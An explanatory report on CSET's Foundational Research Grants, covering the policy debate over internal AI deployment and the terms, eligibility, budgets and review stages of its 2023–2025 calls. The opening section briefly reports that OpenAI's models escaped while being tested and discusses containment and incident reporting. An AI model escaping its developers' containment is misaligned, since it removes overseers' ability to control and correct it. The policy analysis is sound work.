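In a Fortune op-ed, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) argued that the attack exposed a blind spot in policy. The US government had recently begun, in effect, to require safety tests before companies widely release their most advanced models, but Toner objected that focusing on release dates ignores how extensively companies use these models themselves. Toner proposed running the same tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models available inside each company. In the longer term, Toner suggested, regulators could borrow ideas from other industries, such as the examiners who work inside major banks. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) also called for safeguards on both risky internal uses and public releases.

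Existing law partly covers internal use. Delaney and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, although they have wide discretion over what to include. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models arguably imposes similar duties on the companies that sign it.

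But Toner wrote that no current policy would have required anyone to tell the public or a government about the attack, and this appears to be right for California. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines them narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack did not trigger this requirement. They also describe the limits of the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

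Quarterly tests would also leave a gap, because a company could start using a model internally and release it six weeks later, between two tests. Delaney and colleagues would instead require a company to write a risk report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why this is safe. Neither proposal removes the danger of the tests themselves. OpenAI's models escaped while the company was still measuring what they could do, so a developer also needs to contain a new model securely before it knows how dangerous the model is.

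## Eligibility, award sizes and the selection process

The application terms changed much less than the research topics. In both 2023 and 2024, FRG offered up to $750,000 per project to teams led by universities or nonprofits, and chose among applicants in four stages.

The evidence on the internal deployment call is second-hand. The newsletter *Digital Trade and Data Governance News* listed the call with a higher maximum of $1,000,000, in an issue that seems to date from June 2025. Grantable's directory entry of May 2025 gives the same figure. The figure probably comes from the call itself in both cases, so it is likely to be right, but neither source gives the full terms.

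| | AI assurance (2023) | Model releases (2024) | Internal deployment (2025, second-hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project leader's institution | Higher education or nonprofit research | Same; international institutions welcome | Unknown |
| Maximum award | $750,000 | $750,000; much smaller requests welcome | $1,000,000 |
| Limit on indirect costs | 10% | 10% | Unknown |
| Duration | 6–24 months, ending by December 2025 | 3–24 or 6–24 months (the call gives both) | 3–24 months |
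| Expression of interest due | August 1, 2023 | July 3, 2024 | June 30, 2025 |
| Discussions end | September 12, 2023 | July 26, 2024 | Unknown |
| Proposal due | October 24, 2023 | September 6, 2024 | Unknown |
| Selection by | December 5, 2023 | October 4, 2024 | Unknown |

### Who could apply

The principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, had to be based at an institution of higher education or a nonprofit research organization. This ruled out projects led by AI companies' staff or by researchers without a host institution. CSET set no such condition for the rest of the team, so a professor could presumably have included an engineer from a company.

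For the 2024 call, the rule meant that the people with the most experience releasing frontier models generally could not lead a project, because most worked for the companies that built them. CSET gave no reason for the rule, but it suits a call for publicly available tools that outsiders could use to judge those companies.

A footnote in the 2024 call welcomed international institutions but warned that they might face additional administrative burdens if they won a grant. The 2023 call didn't mention international institutions. All five university grants on CSET's July 2026 list went to US universities.

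The other four grants went to nonprofits. One of these, the Python Software Foundation, mainly supports a programming language and is not an obvious "research organization". Its grant did not come from a call, so FRG may be more flexible about eligibility for such grants.

### How much of an award pays for research

The $750,000 maximum included indirect costs, which are the host institution's overheads, such as buildings and administration. FRG capped these at 10% but did not specify 10% of what. There are two possible readings:

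- If the limit is 10% of the whole award, the host can take $75,000, which leaves $675,000 for the project.
- If it is 10% of direct costs (the money spent on the project itself), the project gets $750,000 / 1.1, or about $681,800, and the host gets about $68,200.

CSET described the award as "including no more than 10% indirect costs", which fits a cap of 10% of the total award better than a cap of 10% of direct costs. On a $750,000 award, overheads of $75,000 would meet the first cap but break the second, because they would be 11.1% of direct costs. Overheads of about $68,200, or 9.1% of the total, would satisfy both, so a cautious applicant would have used the lower figure.

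Either way, the limit could be a serious constraint for a host with high overheads. Without a cap, a university that normally adds 50% to direct costs, for example, would split a $750,000 award into $500,000 for the project and $250,000 for itself. The cap would move at least $175,000 of the university's share to the research. But on a project with direct costs of $675,000, the university would normally collect $337,500 in overheads, and here it would receive only $75,000. It would have to find the remaining $262,500 elsewhere or do without it. That might be harder for a small nonprofit with few other sources of income than for a large university.

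### How long projects could last

The 2023 call allowed projects of up to 24 months but required them to end by December 2025. Since FRG planned to make its selections by December 5, 2023, a team that wanted the full two years had less than four weeks to sign the grant agreement and start work.

Such delays may have been substantial. Tim Rudner's grant dates from June 2024, six months after the selection deadline. If it came from the 2023 call, which is uncertain, the project could have run for at most about 19 months before the end date. CSET did not explain the end date, but it coincides with the end of the period for which CSET had reported its main funding, so the limit may have come from FRG's own budget.

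The 2024 call had no fixed end date, but it gave two conflicting ranges for the permitted project duration. The summary on the first page gives 3–24 months and the submission guidelines give 6–24. FRG probably intended the three-month minimum, because elsewhere in the call CSET invited "simpler or shorter projects", and the newsletter gives 3–24 months for the internal deployment call. The guidelines probably kept the six-month minimum from 2023 by mistake.

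### The four stages

An applicant began by emailing FRG an expression of interest of one or two pages. It had to include a table with five entries: the principal investigator, other key personnel, the host institution, a rough cost estimate and the expected duration. Three short texts made up the rest:

- the goals of the research, in up to 200 words;
- the research approach, in up to 200 words;
- the relevance of the work to the call, in up to 300 words.

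The relevance text had the highest word limit and the most specific instructions. Applicants had to connect their work explicitly to the call's topics of interest. A team answering the 2024 call might, for example, have proposed a study of "unlearning" hazardous knowledge. Its goal might be to measure how much of the knowledge fine-tuning brings back, and its approach would cover the choice of models and tests. To show relevance, the team would have to explain how the result could change a release decision. If a day of fine-tuning on one computer restored the knowledge, a developer should not rely on unlearning to make published weights safe.

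This first stage mainly tested whether the idea fitted the call and whether the team, cost and timescale were plausible. It could not test the method in depth, because 200 words leave little room for technical detail. FRG did not expect final details at this point, so unsuccessful applicants lost little time. But with such a short form, reviewers may have to rely on what they already know about the applicants, which could favor established researchers.

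FRG then invited selected applicants to discuss and develop their ideas with its leadership over one to three informal calls. In the unlearning example, FRG might have asked whether the results would hold for larger models, and the team might have added a larger model to its plan. The calls could improve a project before anyone had written a full budget, and they gave FRG considerable early influence over the research.

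After the calls, FRG asked selected applicants for a proposal of about four to six pages. It had to cover the project's scope and goals, milestones and timeline, and budget, with a brief explanation of the costs. This tested whether the team could do the work with the time and money it requested. The unlearning team would now have to say when it would finish testing each model and how much computing time this would take. If it planned to test the largest model only in the last month, a reviewer could reasonably worry that it would never get the most useful result.

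In the final stage, reviewers assessed the proposals and chose which projects to fund. CSET named the same two main criteria in both years: relevance to the research scope, and technical feasibility and merit. A project could do well on one and badly on the other. A forecast of how reliable AI will be in 20 years would be highly relevant to the 2023 call, but would be feasible only if the team had a credible way to make one. The benchmark improvements that the 2023 call discouraged could be feasible but were less relevant to its scope.

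CSET didn't say how reviewers would weight the criteria, or whether the reviewers would include anyone outside FRG. It also didn't give the total budget for either call or the number of projects it expected to fund, so applicants could not estimate their chances.

### A faster schedule in 2024

FRG allowed 126 days from the first deadline to final selection in 2023, and 93 days in 2024.

| Period | 2023 | 2024 |
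|---|---|---|
| First deadline to end of discussions | 42 days | 23 days |
| End of discussions to proposal deadline | 42 days | 42 days |
| Proposal deadline to final selection | 42 days | 28 days |
| Total | 126 days | 93 days |

The entire 33-day reduction came from the periods when FRG read submissions, held discussions or reviewed proposals. Applicants still had six weeks after the discussions to write a proposal, but the shorter discussion period left less time to rethink a project, especially as FRG also had to choose whom to invite within those 23 days.

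Applicants also needed time before the first deadline to find a call and assemble a team. CSET's newsletter advertised the assurance call on June 15, 2023, 47 days before expressions of interest were due. A team that first saw the call there would have received a final decision up to 173 days later, after spending much of that time waiting for FRG. That is long enough for a new model to make a planned experiment less useful.

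### Is the internal deployment call still open?

The internal deployment call is probably closed to new applicants. The reported deadline for expressions of interest was June 30, 2025, more than a year ago, and there is no sign that FRG extended it. Grantable lists the deadline as "Rolling / Open", but this is weak evidence that the call is still open, because the directory uses the same label for five of the six unrelated grants on the page.

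In July 2026, CSET listed the call as still "In progress" and the two earlier calls as "Closed". FRG may still have been choosing projects or settling the terms of grants. If so, the process had become much slower, since a schedule like the earlier ones would have produced decisions by early November 2025. CSET may also not have updated the page. The label probably doesn't refer to ongoing funded research, because CSET had marked the 2024 call "Closed" even though a two-year project from that call could still have been running.

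The program appears to be continuing, since the site menu on *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, a CSET job advertisement last modified in September 2026, still lists FRG among CSET's initiatives. The program's page gives no procedure for applying outside a call, so a team with a new idea would have to contact FRG directly or wait for the next call.
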